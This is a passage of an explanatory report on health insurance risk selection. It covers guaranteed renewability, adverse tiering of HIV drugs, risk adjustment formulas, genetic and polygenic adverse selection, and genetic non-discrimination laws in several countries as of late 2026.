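The law would have let the insurer be less lenient. In six of the ten states in the study, it could charge one group 25 times as much as another. It also had information about its customers' health. New groups filled in a questionnaire about 15 conditions and any claims above $5,000, and the insurer had its own risk score for each existing member, though it seldom used the scores to reassess customers at renewal. Fleitas and colleagues conclude that the insurer was in effect offering guaranteed renewability, although its contracts did not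 mention it. Employers whose workers became healthier got lower premiums, while those whose workers became sicker saw almost no increase, as one would expect if the insurer had to stop healthy groups from leaving.

This weakens the idea that an insurer will always use a better prediction to raise a sick customer's price. The protection had a large gap, though, because many people didn't stay with the insurer. Only 37% of the yearly records belonged to people who stayed throughout the study. Fleitas and colleagues calculated how much yearly income people would give up to avoid unpredictable premiums and medical bills over ten years. It came to $4,290 if the insurer passed on all changes in risk, $3,010 under its actual practice, and $1,960 under community rating. The insurer's actual practice therefore achieved 55% of the reduction that community rating would have. These amounts shrink considerably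 if people dislike risk much less than the study assumes, but their order stays the same.

The evidence comes from one insurer, which could end the practice without notice because it is unwritten. The practice also depends on healthy groups paying somewhat more than they cost, so a rival with a better risk model could undermine it by drawing those groups away.

Guaranteed renewability also ties sick people to their insurer. Insurers must keep renewing Medigap policies, for example, but federal law gives policyholders no general right to switch to another. In 1995 the economist John Cochrane proposed a way round this. As Handel and colleagues describe it, a one-year policy would cover both medical bills and changes in health. In the example, each of the 100 people who fell ill would receive $18,000 along with their medical care, and could put it towards any insurer's $20,000 premium. In theory,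 this removes reclassification risk completely and leaves people free to change insurers.

The plan needs a reliable measure of how much a person's expected cost has changed, so better prediction would help it. Getting insurers and customers to keep their commitments is harder. Insurers must have enough money to pay when many people fall ill. People whose health improves must pay back their gains, perhaps from money they deposited in advance, even though they have a strong incentive to leave once they can buy cheap cover elsewhere.

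None of these arrangements helps much when the cover belongs to an employer. Workers who lose their jobs also lose their place in the employer's pool, however long they have paid into it. KFF's *Pre-existing Conditions* estimates that 54 million adults could become uninsurable in this way if insurers could again apply pre-2014 rules.

### What follows from losing cover

*Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics* (Ho, Ali and Caals, 2020) reports that most studies find health insurance improves health and lowers the risk of death, and that disabled people and people with HIV gain more than the general population. Continuous cover also works better than intermittent cover, so a gap of a few months between jobs or a year-long exclusion can do harm even if the person is insured again afterwards.

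The fear of losing cover also affects people who still have it. A worker with a serious illness has good reason to stay in an unsuitable job if leaving means a new health check, which economists call job lock. But an employer's insurance pool is also more stable when workers can't easily change jobs. Handel and colleagues cite a study by Keith Crocker and John Moran that found employers provide more insurance in occupations where people stay longer. Staff who can't easily leave keep sharing costs even after they learn who is healthy, so sick workers' protection depends partly on their colleagues staying.

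A refusal can also have effects outside health care. If a lender requires life insurance for a mortgage, an applicant who can't get a policy may lose the loan.

### Wrong predictions about rare conditions

An insurer can estimate the average cost of a common disease quite precisely, but it may have data on only a few past patients with a rare one. Suppose yearly bills for people with a certain disease have a standard deviation of $60,000. With 10,000 past patients, the estimated average would typically be off by about $600. With 25 patients, it would typically be off by about $12,000, and a $500,000 transplant for one of them would raise the average by $20,000.

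A model can reduce this error by grouping the rare disease with similar, more common ones, as Franklin's clusters of diagnosis codes do. This makes the estimate steadier, but it may be wrong for everyone with the rare disease if their treatment is unusual. Old claims can also mislead when a new medicine changes the cost of treatment. Some patients will gain from these errors by being charged too little. But patients who are charged too much will struggle to prove it because there are few similar people to compare them with. An insurer that is unsure of a patient's risk may also refuse to cover them. Ho and colleagues warn that small, separate datasets could penalise people who are already vulnerable.

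They also mention a widely used American algorithm that gave Black patients the same risk scores as white patients who were much healthier. Scores that are too low would keep premiums down if an insurer used them for pricing. But if it used them to choose people for extra care, as it might with the model for very costly members described earlier, sick people would miss out on help.

### When closer assessment opens cover

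Blunt rules also deny people cover. An insurer that refuses everyone with diabetes treats a person whose blood sugar has been under control for years the same as someone with failing kidneys. Suppose ten people with diabetes apply, eight with an expected cost of $6,000 each and two with an expected cost of $80,000 each. An insurer that knows only the diagnosis would have to charge each person $20,800 to break even. The eight would probably not buy at that price, so it is simpler to refuse all ten. If the insurer can tell them apart, it can offer the eight cover for $6,000 each.

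In the guides that Claxton and colleagues reviewed, one insurer refused any family whose child had had three or more ear infections in the past year. Another insurer, which classified applicants more finely on a 12-step price scale, offered cover at the seventh step to a family whose child had had four or more. HIV is a more important case. The insurers in KFF's 2001 test refused the applicant with HIV every time, but some life insurers now accept people whose treatment keeps the virus under control.

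Ho and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no evidence that more detailed risk assessment had excluded high-risk people from cover. This fairly answers claims that exclusion had already been proved, but it is weak evidence that exclusion won't happen, because by then American law had already stopped insurers from using health to price or refuse individual health cover. Researchers could therefore no longer test for exclusion in the country's largest market for such policies.

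As in the pool of 1,000, the effect of closer assessment depends on what cover people had before. If insurers would otherwise refuse all ten people with diabetes, the two with the highest costs lose nothing, but if a community-rated pool already insures all ten, those two end up with a premium of $80,000.

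## Can insurers avoid costly patients when they must charge everyone the same price?

An insurer that must accept every applicant at the same price still decides what its plan covers. It can leave out the hospital that heart patients prefer, or charge members more for a drug that only people with multiple sclerosis take. Patients with those conditions may then choose another insurer.

*Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* (van Kleef, Reuser and colleagues, 2024) compares nine regulated markets and describes many ways insurers can avoid costly patients. Within a plan, they can use hospital networks, charges for particular drugs, waiting times and prior approval requirements to deter these patients. They can also aim advertising at healthy people, answer some customers slowly, or encourage doctors to suggest that an expensive patient switch insurers. AI that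 screens treatment requests or denies claims could deter costly members too. The insurer doesn't need to know which applicants are ill, because patients sort themselves by the plans they choose, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model.

### Drug lists

A plan's list of covered drugs, called a formulary, usually has several price tiers. *Screening in Contract Design* (Geruso, Layton and Prinz, 2017; journal version 2019) explains how much a drug's tier can affect what patients pay. A patient might pay about $100 a month for an expensive brand-name drug on a middle tier. On the "specialty" tier, the patient often pays a percentage of the drug's price, which can exceed $1,000 a month until the patient reaches the yearly limit on out-of-pocket costs. Plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act must cover at least one drug in each class, but the rule doesn't specify the tier.

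In May 2014, a formal complaint to the US health department accused Florida insurers of putting every HIV drug, including generics, in the most expensive tier. In *Using Drugs to Discriminate* (2015), Jacobs and Sommers looked for the same practice, which they called adverse tiering, by checking how 48 plans in 12 states priced a common class of HIV drugs. Six of the states had insurers named in the complaint, and the other six were the most populous states without any.

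Twelve of the 48 plans showed adverse tiering. Their members with HIV paid an average of $4,892 a year for HIV drugs, compared with $1,615 in the other plans, according to AJMC's *Insurers Find New Way to Discriminate Against Patients*. The plans with adverse tiering had lower premiums, but Healio (2015) reports that a patient would still have paid about $3,000 more a year after accounting for the lower premiums.

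The researchers chose half the states because of the complaint, so one in four is not a national estimate. But five of the 12 plans were in the other six states, so the practice went beyond the insurers already accused. Insurers can reasonably put one costly drug on a high tier to steer patients towards a cheaper one that works as well. That reason doesn't apply when every drug for the condition is on the high tier.

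The practice continued. *Access to a novel first-line single-tablet HIV antiretroviral regimen* tracked two single-tablet HIV treatments in the same market. The share of plans placing them on a specialty tier rose from 14% for one and 9% for the other in 2018 to 19% for each in 2020. This is weaker evidence that insurers avoid costly patients than adverse tiering is, because a plan might have offered other HIV drugs more cheaply. Meanwhile, plans required prior approval less often.

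US rules now treat adverse tiering as "presumptively discriminatory", even if a plan puts only most, not all, of the drugs for a condition on a high tier, according to the text quoted in the HIV+Hepatitis Policy Institute's *Comments on 2025 draft letter to issuers in the federally-facilitated exchanges*. A year later, in its *Comments on 2026 draft letter to issuers in the federally-facilitated exchanges*, the advocacy group complained that the regulator appeared to be backtracking, although the rule remained in force. Public pressure may also work. Blue Cross NC took HIV drugs off its costliest tiers after two advocacy groups complained, but Fierce Healthcare, in *Blue Cross NC removes HIV drugs from costly price tiers*, could not establish whether a regulator had forced the change.

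Regulators also have to decide what counts as discrimination. In *Discrimination, by what yardstick?*, Berry discusses a proposal to flag plans that restrict unusually many drugs in a class. If enough insurers restrict the same drugs, none of their plans will be unusual. Comparing benefits within a single plan, as American law requires for mental health care, avoids this problem, but it isn't always clear which benefits are comparable.

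### Paying insurers more for sicker members

Bans leave insurers with a financial reason to look for something the ban doesn't cover. Risk adjustment, the system of transfers between insurers mentioned earlier, tries to remove the reason itself. Rose, Bergquist and Layton (2017), in *Computational health economics for identification of unprofitable health care enrollees*, give a simplified version of the American formula. The regulator first gives each member a risk score, based mainly on age, sex and diagnoses. It then compares the score with the market average:

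transfer = (member's score / average score − 1) × average cost

If the premium equals the average cost, the insurer's total revenue for a member is the average cost multiplied by the member's relative score.

In the pool of 1,000 from the earlier sections, the average cost is $3,800. The 100 people with the condition cost 5.26 times the average, so an insurer receives a transfer of $16,200 for each of them on top of the premium. The other 900 cost 0.53 times the average, and an insurer pays $1,800 for each of them. Revenue for each member then matches that member's expected cost. The transfers total $1.62 million, the same amount as the cross-subsidy, but the money now also moves between insurers when one has more of the sick members.

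Geruso and colleagues checked how well the real system worked in 2015. Using the medical claims of 11.7 million people with other commercial insurance, they calculated what each person would have cost and earned an insurer in the individual market. They then grouped people by which of 220 classes of drugs they took. Patients taking one type of angina drug cost $24,129 a year on average, while the premium was $4,200. Risk adjustment added $17,878. Reinsurance, a temporary scheme that paid half of each person's claims between $45,000 and $250,000, added $3,680, so the insurer would have made about $1,600 per patient.

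Insurers came close to breaking even on patients in most drug classes, so for most patients high costs no longer meant losses. But people taking a class of drugs that includes a common multiple sclerosis treatment cost about $61,000 and brought in only $47,000. Insurers also stood to lose money on people taking drugs for addiction and on women taking some drugs for infertility, which the formula did not count.

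The researchers then tested whether insurers acted on these losses. They compared 501 plans in the individual market, covering 10.2 million people, with about 3,200 self-insured employer plans, which don't have to compete for healthy customers. If insurers restricted a drug only because it was poor value, employers should restrict it too. In the 5% of drug classes where insurers had the strongest reason to deter patients, individual plans were about 30 percentage points more likely than employer plans to put a drug on a specialty tier, require prior approval or refuse to cover it.

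Insurers also restricted cheap drugs, including generics, if the people who took them were unprofitable overall, so a wish to save money on drugs doesn't explain the restrictions well. On average, the drugs in a class accounted for only 6% of their users' total medical costs. Geruso and colleagues did not find a strong incentive to deter users of antiviral drugs, the class that includes some HIV medicines, but that class is too broad to show whether people with HIV were unprofitable.

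Risk adjustment changes which patients insurers want to avoid. An insurer may prefer a very expensive patient to one with moderate costs if the formula pays enough for the first but too little for the second.

### A formula that is right on average

Suppose the formula pays $9,000 for each patient with a given diagnosis. Of every eight such patients, five cost $6,000 and three cost $14,000. The eight together cost $72,000, so the payment matches their average cost. But an insurer gains $3,000 on each of the five and loses $5,000 on each of the three.

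Suppose an insurer breaks even on patients with a certain diagnosis. If it can't tell the costly ones from the rest, it has no reason to avoid the group. An insurer with a better model might discover that the costly patients usually take a particular drug, and move that drug to its highest cost-sharing tier. If it has 800 patients with the diagnosis and half of its 300 costly ones leave for a rival, it now makes $750,000 a year on the group. A rival that started with the same mix of 800 now loses $750,000 a year and has a strong reason to copy the restriction. Patients who need the drug could end up with no good plan, even if no insurer wanted that result.

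Rose and colleagues tested how easily machine learning could find such opportunities. They took the position of a profit-maximising insurer and used data on about two million people chosen to resemble customers in the individual market. They predicted how much an insurer would lose on each person after risk adjustment, using 239 yes-or-no facts about the drugs that person took. A combination of 15 models had an R² of 4.6%.

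An R² that small can still matter because of the square-root rule from the earlier section on prediction. Actual gains and losses had a standard deviation of about $15,600, so well-calibrated predictions with that R² would have a standard deviation of about $3,350. The researchers left out reinsurance, which would have reduced some of the largest losses. A single penalised regression, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors, did 98.7% as well as the full combination, and the neural networks did worse. Insurers therefore did not need advanced AI to find the formula's errors, at least with these data.

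### Hospitals, advertising and service

Hospital networks raise a problem that better health data can't solve. Shepard (2022), in *Hospital Network Competition and Adverse Selection*, studied the insurance exchange in Massachusetts, where plans that covered the most prestigious hospitals attracted costly members. Some were sicker in ways the payment formula missed. Others were no sicker than average for their diagnosis but were loyal to hospitals that charge more. If the formula pays $10,000 for an illness that costs $10,000 to treat at an ordinary hospital and $15,000 at a famous one, an insurer loses $5,000 on each patient who insists on the famous one, and it can avoid that loss by leaving the hospital out of its network.

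Excluding these hospitals may still benefit members as a whole. *Hospital Network Competition and Adverse Selection*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the Massachusetts study, reports that the savings were three to six times what consumers lost. But that comparison is an average, and someone with a rare condition may need a specialist who works only at the excluded hospital. The summary suggests giving access to the patients who most need such hospitals, whichever plan they chose.

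Advertising can change who applies. *Advertising and Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* (Aizawa and Kim, 2018) found that Medicare Advantage insurers adjusted their advertising to how much they could gain from selection. The advertising attracted healthy people who had just become eligible, and members who joined benefited because it substantially lowered premiums. However, van Kleef and colleagues count money spent purely on selection as waste, because one insurer's gain is another's loss.

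In the individual market, *Public and Private Provision of Information in Market-Based Public Programs* (Aizawa and Kim, 2025) found that government advertising increased the number of people with insurance. Private advertising had at most a modest effect, as one would expect if insurers mainly compete for people who would have bought cover anyway.

Poor service is harder to detect. An insurer might take longer to answer enquiries from people in high-cost regions, a tactic van Kleef and colleagues mention. Regulators can read a drug list, but they would have to test an insurer's response times to notice a delay of a few days.

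### What a regulator can do with a better model

The regulator can use prediction too. In the example, if it learns to tell the two groups apart, it can pay $6,000 for each of the five and $14,000 for each of the three. The insurer then has nothing to gain from its own model. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) makes the general point that insurers will select patients unless payments are accurate, and that accurate predictions have no effect until payments reflect them.

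Partly improving the formula can weaken insurers' overall incentive to select patients but strengthen their incentive to avoid the costly patients it still misses. Suppose the new formula recognises two of the three costly patients and pays $14,000 for each. It pays $7,333 for each of the other six patients, which is their average cost including the costly patient it misses. The insurer's gain on each cheap patient falls from $3,000 to $1,333, but its loss on the missed patient rises from $5,000 to $6,667. A formula is most likely to miss people with rare conditions, whose costs are the hardest to estimate.

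Insurers also have more recent cost data than the regulator's formula uses. The American formula for 2027 is based on costs from 2021 to 2023, according to *Final 2027 HHS-HCC Risk Adjustment Model Impact Estimates* (Chin, Hayes and McClintick, 2026). If a treatment became expensive in 2025, those figures won't include the increase, but an insurer will already have the bills. Because the regulator publishes its formula, an insurer can calculate in advance for which patients the formula will underpay.

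More detailed payments also reward insurers for making patients look sicker. If one extra code moves a patient from the $6,000 group to the $14,000 group, recording it earns the insurer $8,000, whether or not the code is accurate. Rival insurers bear the cost in the US individual market, where transfers between insurers must balance, while the federal government bears it in Medicare Advantage. A formula can use prescriptions as well as diagnoses, as the one for the individual market now does, but then an insurer may profit from a prescription that the patient doesn't need.

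Past spending predicts future spending well, but basing payments on it is even riskier because it weakens an insurer's incentive to cut waste. If each dollar an insurer spends this year raises next year's payment by 50 cents, cutting a wasteful dollar saves it only 50 cents. Reimbursing part of an insurer's actual costs has the same drawback. If the regulator takes half of every gain and covers half of every loss in the example, the loss on a costly patient falls from $5,000 to $2,500, but the insurer also keeps only half of what it saves by managing care better.

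Chan (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals*, argues that recalculating payments every year can penalise prevention, and that a formula with a high R² can even make people worse off. Suppose good care keeps a patient in the $6,000 group for ten years when they would otherwise have moved to the $14,000 group, saving $80,000 in treatment. If the formula uses the previous year's diagnoses, the insurer keeps only the first year's $8,000 saving, because in the other nine years its payment would have risen to match the higher cost. It would therefore turn down a $10,000 programme that saved $80,000. If the formula uses the current year's diagnoses, as in the US individual market, the insurer gains nothing even in the first year. Chan proposes basing payments on expected profits and losses over the whole time a member stays with the insurer.

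### Dutch insurers that advertised for sick members

The Netherlands shows that well-designed payments can make insurers want costly patients. Under the system introduced in 2006, insurers receive extra money for members with certain diseases, including diabetes, chronic heart failure and the lung disease COPD. *Health sector solidarity* (Saltman, 2015) reports that insurers welcomed these patients and sometimes advertised for them. There are no figures on how common this was, but insurers that receive the same amount for everybody would be expected to avoid such patients.

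The Dutch formula has since become one of the most elaborate. By 2024, it used several years of past costs, along with members' age, sex, social circumstances and earlier use of hospitals, drugs, medical devices and physiotherapy. Even so, van Kleef and colleagues expect insurers in all nine markets they studied, including the Dutch one, to profit from healthy people and lose money on sick ones. Insurers' options for responding depend on how much of the plan they control.

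| Market | What payments are based on | What insurers can vary in the basic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Detailed health data; insurers bear only 7.5% of spending | Almost nothing |
| Germany | Detailed health data, plus 80% of a person's costs above €100,000 | Little |
| Netherlands | Detailed health data | Networks, optional deductibles |
| US individual market | Detailed health data, plus 60% of a person's costs above $1 million | Patients' charges, networks |
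| Israel | Mainly age, sex and place of residence | Networks |
| Australia | Shared claims, with no forecast of members' costs | Benefits, patients' charges, networks |

Dutch insurers can also avoid costly patients through the supplementary policies they sell for services such as dental care and physiotherapy. The law separates these policies from basic cover, but 99% of people with a supplementary policy buy both from the same insurer. If an insurer refuses someone supplementary cover, that person will therefore probably take their basic policy elsewhere too. Van Kleef and colleagues call this a powerful tool for selection, although their comparison measures insurers' opportunities and incentives to select patients, not how often they do so.

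### When good prevention attracts the wrong customers

Caring well for sick people can also make a plan unprofitable. Chan (2026) argues in *Risk Design* that a plan with excellent prevention can reduce its claims and still end up worse off, because it may attract the customers who expect to use that prevention most.

Suppose an insurer has 100 patients who cost $14,000 each a year, and the formula pays it $9,000 for each. A home-monitoring programme that costs $1,000 per patient and prevents $3,000 of hospital bills for each would save the insurer $200,000 a year. But if the programme attracts 80 similar patients from rival plans, the insurer loses $3,000 on each of them even after the savings, or $240,000 in total. The insurer is then $40,000 worse off than without the programme, though 180 patients get better care at a lower total cost.

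Chan describes the insurer's position as a trilemma. Rothschild and Stiglitz's market, with one plan for low-risk people and another for high-risk people, illustrates this most simply. If the low-risk plan offers excellent prevention, high-risk people will want to join it. Insurers can weaken the prevention, stop separating the two groups, or subsidise the high-risk plan so that its members stay.

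Competition discourages a preventive service only if high-risk people value it more than others do. A programme that appeals equally to everyone brings in an ordinary mix of customers, and the insurer can keep the savings. Broader cover can encourage prevention, because an insurer that pays more of the eventual bill saves more by avoiding it. The harm is greatest when patients can't buy the missing service themselves. Losing these services leaves people with preventable illness, whereas selection between insurers usually just moves costs from one to another.

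Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that people take to avoid HIV infection, is a practical case. *Leveraging existing market incentives to increase HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis access* (Ratevosian, Piselli and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about a third of the Americans who would benefit from PrEP were using it in 2023. A person taking PrEP costs an insurer money but doesn't have the disease, so a formula based on diagnoses doesn't compensate the insurer. Since 2026, the American formula has included a separate payment for members who take PrEP, the first for a cost that doesn't come from an active illness. Chin and colleagues estimate that this payment will make up only 0.7% of total risk scores in the individual market in 2027, but the amount per user matters more than that share to an insurer deciding whether to make PrEP easy to get.

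## What if patients can predict their own illness and insurers may not ask?

Someone with a genetic test result or a computer forecast of their health may know more about their future claims than any insurer does, and many countries stop insurers from asking for this information. A pool can then lose healthy members who know they are overpaying, even if no rival insurer can identify them. Siegelman doubted that customers know enough about their own risk to harm insurance pools much, but better tests could change that.

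### A gene that insurers didn't ask about

Huntington's disease is a degenerative brain disorder that affects about one in 10,000 people in populations of European descent. A mutation in a single gene causes it, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. Symptoms usually start between the ages of 30 and 50. People then need care for ten years or more, and die about 20 years after the first symptoms. A test available since 1993 shows who carries the mutation, and carriers develop the disease unless they die of something else first.

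*Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) examines how this knowledge affects purchases of long-term care insurance, which pays for help at home or in a nursing home. It uses a study of about 1,000 people in the United States and Canada who had an affected parent but no symptoms and no test result when they joined. About a tenth later took the test. The researchers could not see the results, so they inferred them for 67 people from later symptoms or what people said about their own chances.

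In a general survey of older Americans, 10% had long-term care insurance, compared with 25% of untested people with an affected parent and about half of those who knew they carried the mutation. Carriers were about 30 percentage points more likely to have insurance than people who had tested negative. This is the best comparison because children inherit the mutation by chance, but the groups were small.

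The buyers had not lied, because application forms asked about diagnosed illness but not about genetic risk or parents' diseases. For each dollar of premium, an ordinary customer could expect 82 cents in benefits, a 40-year-old with a 50% risk could expect $2.40, and a known carrier could expect almost $4. Surprisingly, half the carriers still did not buy. Oster and colleagues suggest that some expected Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to pay for their care, or thought insurers would refuse them.

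They then modelled a single insurer selling one policy to ordinary and high-risk customers at the same price. When high-risk customers are rare, ordinary customers' premiums cover the extra cost. Once high-risk customers exceed about 2.5% of the population, the insurer can no longer make a profit by selling to both groups. It then raises the price from roughly $1,350 a year to more than $1,700, which no ordinary customer will pay. Under a different assumption about demand, the threshold is about 5%.

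In 2009, the high-risk group would have been only about 0.1% of the population even if everyone eligible had taken every relevant test. Keeping results private therefore helped high-risk customers and cost other customers very little. Beyond the tipping point, keeping them private would help neither group, because ordinary customers would lose their cover and high-risk customers would pay the full cost of theirs anyway.

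### Why insurers refuse people instead of charging more

Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, argues that insurers often reject applicants they know are ill, rather than charge them more, because those applicants know things about their own risk that an insurer can't check. For example, someone who has had a stroke may know whether their children will look after them, whether they will keep up their physiotherapy, and how strongly they want to stay out of a nursing home.

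Suppose stroke survivors fall into four equal groups, whose chances of needing a nursing home are 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. They know their own chances, but the insurer doesn't. A policy that pays $100 must cost $37.50 if everyone buys it. If the 10% group drops out, the price rises to about $47, and if the 20% group follows, it rises to $60. Once only the 80% group remains, the price is $80, which leaves little reason to buy a policy that pays at most $100.

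Hendren measures this obstacle as an implicit tax, the extra a person must pay because riskier people buy the same policy:

implicit tax = [A / (1 − A)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)] − 1

Here r is the person's own chance of a loss, and A is the average chance among everyone whose risk is at least as high. For the 40% group, A is 60%, so the implicit tax is 1.5 ÷ 0.667 − 1, or 125%. Hendren proves that if nobody is willing to pay the tax they face, no insurer can profitably sell any policy, however it varies the price and the amount of cover.

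Hendren tested the theory with a survey that asked older Americans to estimate their chances of events such as entering a nursing home, and then recorded what happened. Insurers' underwriting guides showed which of these people would have been refused cover. The refused group's estimates helped to predict what happened to them, even after Hendren accounted for what insurers could observe. Hendren found no clear sign of such private knowledge among people whom insurers would have accepted. A market for the refused group would have required an implicit tax of 82% for long-term care cover, 66% for disability cover and 42% for life cover.

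Finkelstein and McGarry found that buyers of long-term care insurance were no more costly than other people. Siegelman took this as evidence that cautious, healthy buyers offset the risky ones. Hendren's results suggest another explanation, which is that insurers had already turned away the people who knew most about their own risk.

Better prediction can give high-need patients only limited help. An insurer that knew what a stroke survivor knows could quote a price instead of refusing coverage, but medical claims don't show whether the survivor's daughter is willing to move back home to provide care. Hendren thinks the same theory may explain refusals in health insurance, but he did not test it there.

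### Scores built from a million gene variants

Huntington's disease is unusual because one gene decides almost everything. Most common diseases depend on many gene variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up these effects:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant a person has, and each b is that variant's estimated effect on the disease. A modern score can include more than a million variants. Companies already sell disease reports based on such scores, often for less than $150.

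In *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (2024), Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér asked what would happen to critical illness insurance if customers knew their genetic scores and insurers could not use them. They used data on about 447,000 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank and considered hypothetical policies running from age 35 to 65. They calculated how much risk differed, once the scores were known, among people whom an insurer would charge its standard price based on factors such as age, smoking and family history.

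Scores will improve as researchers study more people, so the team also estimated the effect of future scores. For the lower estimate, the team assumed a score will capture the genetic effects that researchers can already trace to common variants. For the higher one, it assumed a score will capture all the inherited risk implied by twin studies. For prostate cancer, current scores explain 9.9% of the variation in risk, and future ones might explain between 18% and 57%.

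The table shows the lowest implicit tax faced by anyone in the less risky 80% of the standard group. Hendren estimated it at 7–35% in markets that worked and 43–83% in markets that had failed.

| Diseases covered | No scores | Current scores | Future scores, lower estimate | Future scores, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87% | 427% |
| Breast cancer | 7% | 37% | 58% | 110% |
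| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65% | 134% |
| Six diseases together, men | 9% | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Six diseases together, women | 9% | 27% | 46% | 146% |

Real policies cover many diseases, so the last two rows matter most. Such policies stay within the range of working markets with current scores, even if every customer knows their score, but would fall outside it with future scores. Under the lower estimate, a man near the bottom of the standard group would have a 7.8% risk of a covered disease by 65 and one near the top a 50.4% risk, but both would pay the same premium.

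Azevedo and colleagues also simulated a market for heart disease cover in which 30% of people bought a policy. That share fell to 21.4% when customers knew their current scores and to zero when they knew future ones. The collapse is less certain than the increase in selection because it depends on a simple model of how people choose insurance.

The outcome also depends on how many people learn their scores. If only 10% do, selection stays low however good the scores become. If half do, selection in policies covering several diseases comes close to the range seen in failed markets under the lower estimate and falls within it under the higher one. The critical illness market shows little sign of trouble so far. It is growing, and every American insurer in a recent survey reported claims at or below the level it had expected.

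Small studies that Azevedo and colleagues cite suggest that a test result can affect what people buy even if it is not conclusive. The studies looked at a gene variant that doubles or triples the risk of Alzheimer's disease. People who learned that they had it were up to 5.76 times as likely to buy long-term care insurance or plan to buy it.

### Would good forecasts empty Germany's statutory scheme?

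In Germany, some people can choose between a statutory scheme that charges by income and private insurers that charge by risk. *Limiting medical certainties?* (von Ulmenstein, Tretter and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI forecasts would make this choice easier. For example, a man in his late twenties learns that his lifetime risk of cancer is 25%, compared with an average of 47.5% for German men. If a private insurer lowers his premium as a result, he has a reason to leave the statutory scheme. Somebody with an 80% risk has a reason to stay. As healthy people leave, contributions to the statutory scheme rise, which could lead more healthy people to leave and raise contributions again.

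Most Germans cannot leave the scheme, which limits the damage, but those who can leave pay more than average. In 2021, voluntary members made up about 10.4% of the people it insured and paid 21.3% of the contributions. If all of them left, the scheme's income per remaining member would fall by about 12%, before counting any difference in health.

The argument is a thought experiment, and von Ulmenstein and colleagues call for data to test it. It also holds only if private insurers use the forecasts. If the law stopped them, a good forecast would not lower the man's private premium, and his statutory contribution would still depend on his income, so he would have no new financial reason to move. In critical illness insurance, by contrast, people can respond to a good forecast by not buying a policy.

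Von Ulmenstein and colleagues do not think restricting the technology would work. Limiting computing power would fail because some accurate medical models need very little of it. Banning only the forecasts that encourage people to leave the statutory scheme would require someone to make the forecasts first. Withholding results from patients would violate their right to their own medical information, and they could buy a forecast elsewhere. Asking doctors to promote the scheme would damage patients' trust in them. The researchers conclude that the weakness is letting people opt out of the scheme, which was a problem long before AI.

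### What insurers may ask in late 2026

Laws in several countries restrict what insurers may learn from genetic tests. They differ in which kinds of insurance they cover and what information insurers may still use.

| Rule | Cover it protects | What insurers may still use |
|---|---|---|
| US genetic non-discrimination act (2008) | Health insurance | Genetic results for life, disability and long-term care cover, unless a state forbids it |
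| Canadian act (2017) | All insurance | Family history |
| Australian ban (October 2026) | Life insurance | Diagnosed illness |
| UK code | Life, critical illness and income protection | Huntington's results for large life policies; family history |
| Dutch thresholds | Life and disability insurance | Genetic results for cover above the threshold |
| EU "right to be forgotten" | Insurance linked to consumer credit | Past cancer, until a time limit expires |

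The American act also applies to employers, but the Milbank Memorial Fund's *From Fraternities to DNA* points out that it does not cover insurance other than health insurance. It therefore protects people most where they now need it least, since most American health insurers may not price on health at all. A woman with a mutation that causes breast cancer can get health insurance at the ordinary price, but a life insurer in many states may refuse her. Canada's act goes further and makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or the result of one, as a condition of a contract.

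The newest ban, Australia's, took effect on 8 October 2026 and carries penalties of up to A$1.65 million, according to Cueto's *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026). Insurers commit an offence if they ask for genetic information or use it, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) notes that liability is strict, so a prosecutor need not prove intent. The ban also covers whether applicants or their relatives have taken a genetic test or been advised to take one, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026). It replaces a voluntary industry moratorium, which the Actuaries Institute's *Life Insurance* says had come to be seen as inadequate. The government must review the law every five years.

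The Australian Treasury (2026) describes the ban as covering "adverse" results. Letting applicants volunteer good results can undo the protection. Suppose half of applicants have a 2% risk of a $100,000 claim and the other half have an 8% risk. If nobody reveals a result, everyone pays $5,000. If people with good results can show them and pay $2,000, the insurer can infer that the rest are at higher risk and charge them $8,000 without seeing a bad result. People who would rather not know their genetic risk would also face pressure to take a test.

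The UK relies on a voluntary agreement between the government and the insurers' association. *Genomics and insurance in the United Kingdom* (2024) says it applies to life, critical illness and income protection cover. The 2018 version let insurers ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000. The two sides review the agreement every three years, according to RAND's *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure*.

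Under a compromise in Dutch law, insurers may ask for genetic results only when the life or disability cover exceeds a set amount. Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026) explain in *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks* that lawmakers designed these thresholds largely with Huntington's disease in mind.

The protection costs other customers very little because the disease is so rare. Suppose the threshold is €250,000, an ordinary customer has a 5% chance of dying during the policy, and a carrier has a 60% chance. If one in every 10,000 customers is a carrier, each of the others pays about €14 extra over the whole policy. If carriers are five times as likely as other people to buy a policy, each of the others pays about €70 extra.

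With polygenic scores, low-risk customers would overpay by far more at the same threshold. Suppose 80% of customers know that their risk is 2.5% and the other 20% know that theirs is 15%. The average is still 5%, so everyone pays €12,500, but the low-risk customers now pay €6,250 more than their expected cost. Many might decide not to buy insurance.

The right to be forgotten protects people with a past illness. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, insurers must stop using a past cancer diagnosis for insurance linked to consumer credit after a set period of no more than 15 years from the end of treatment. The directive requires countries to apply it from 20 November 2026. France already had a stricter limit of five years for insurance on home loans. Insurers lose little information under these rules, because many survivors' risk has moved much closer to that of other people by then.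 The rules don't help people who finished treatment recently.

### Forecasts that are only partly genetic

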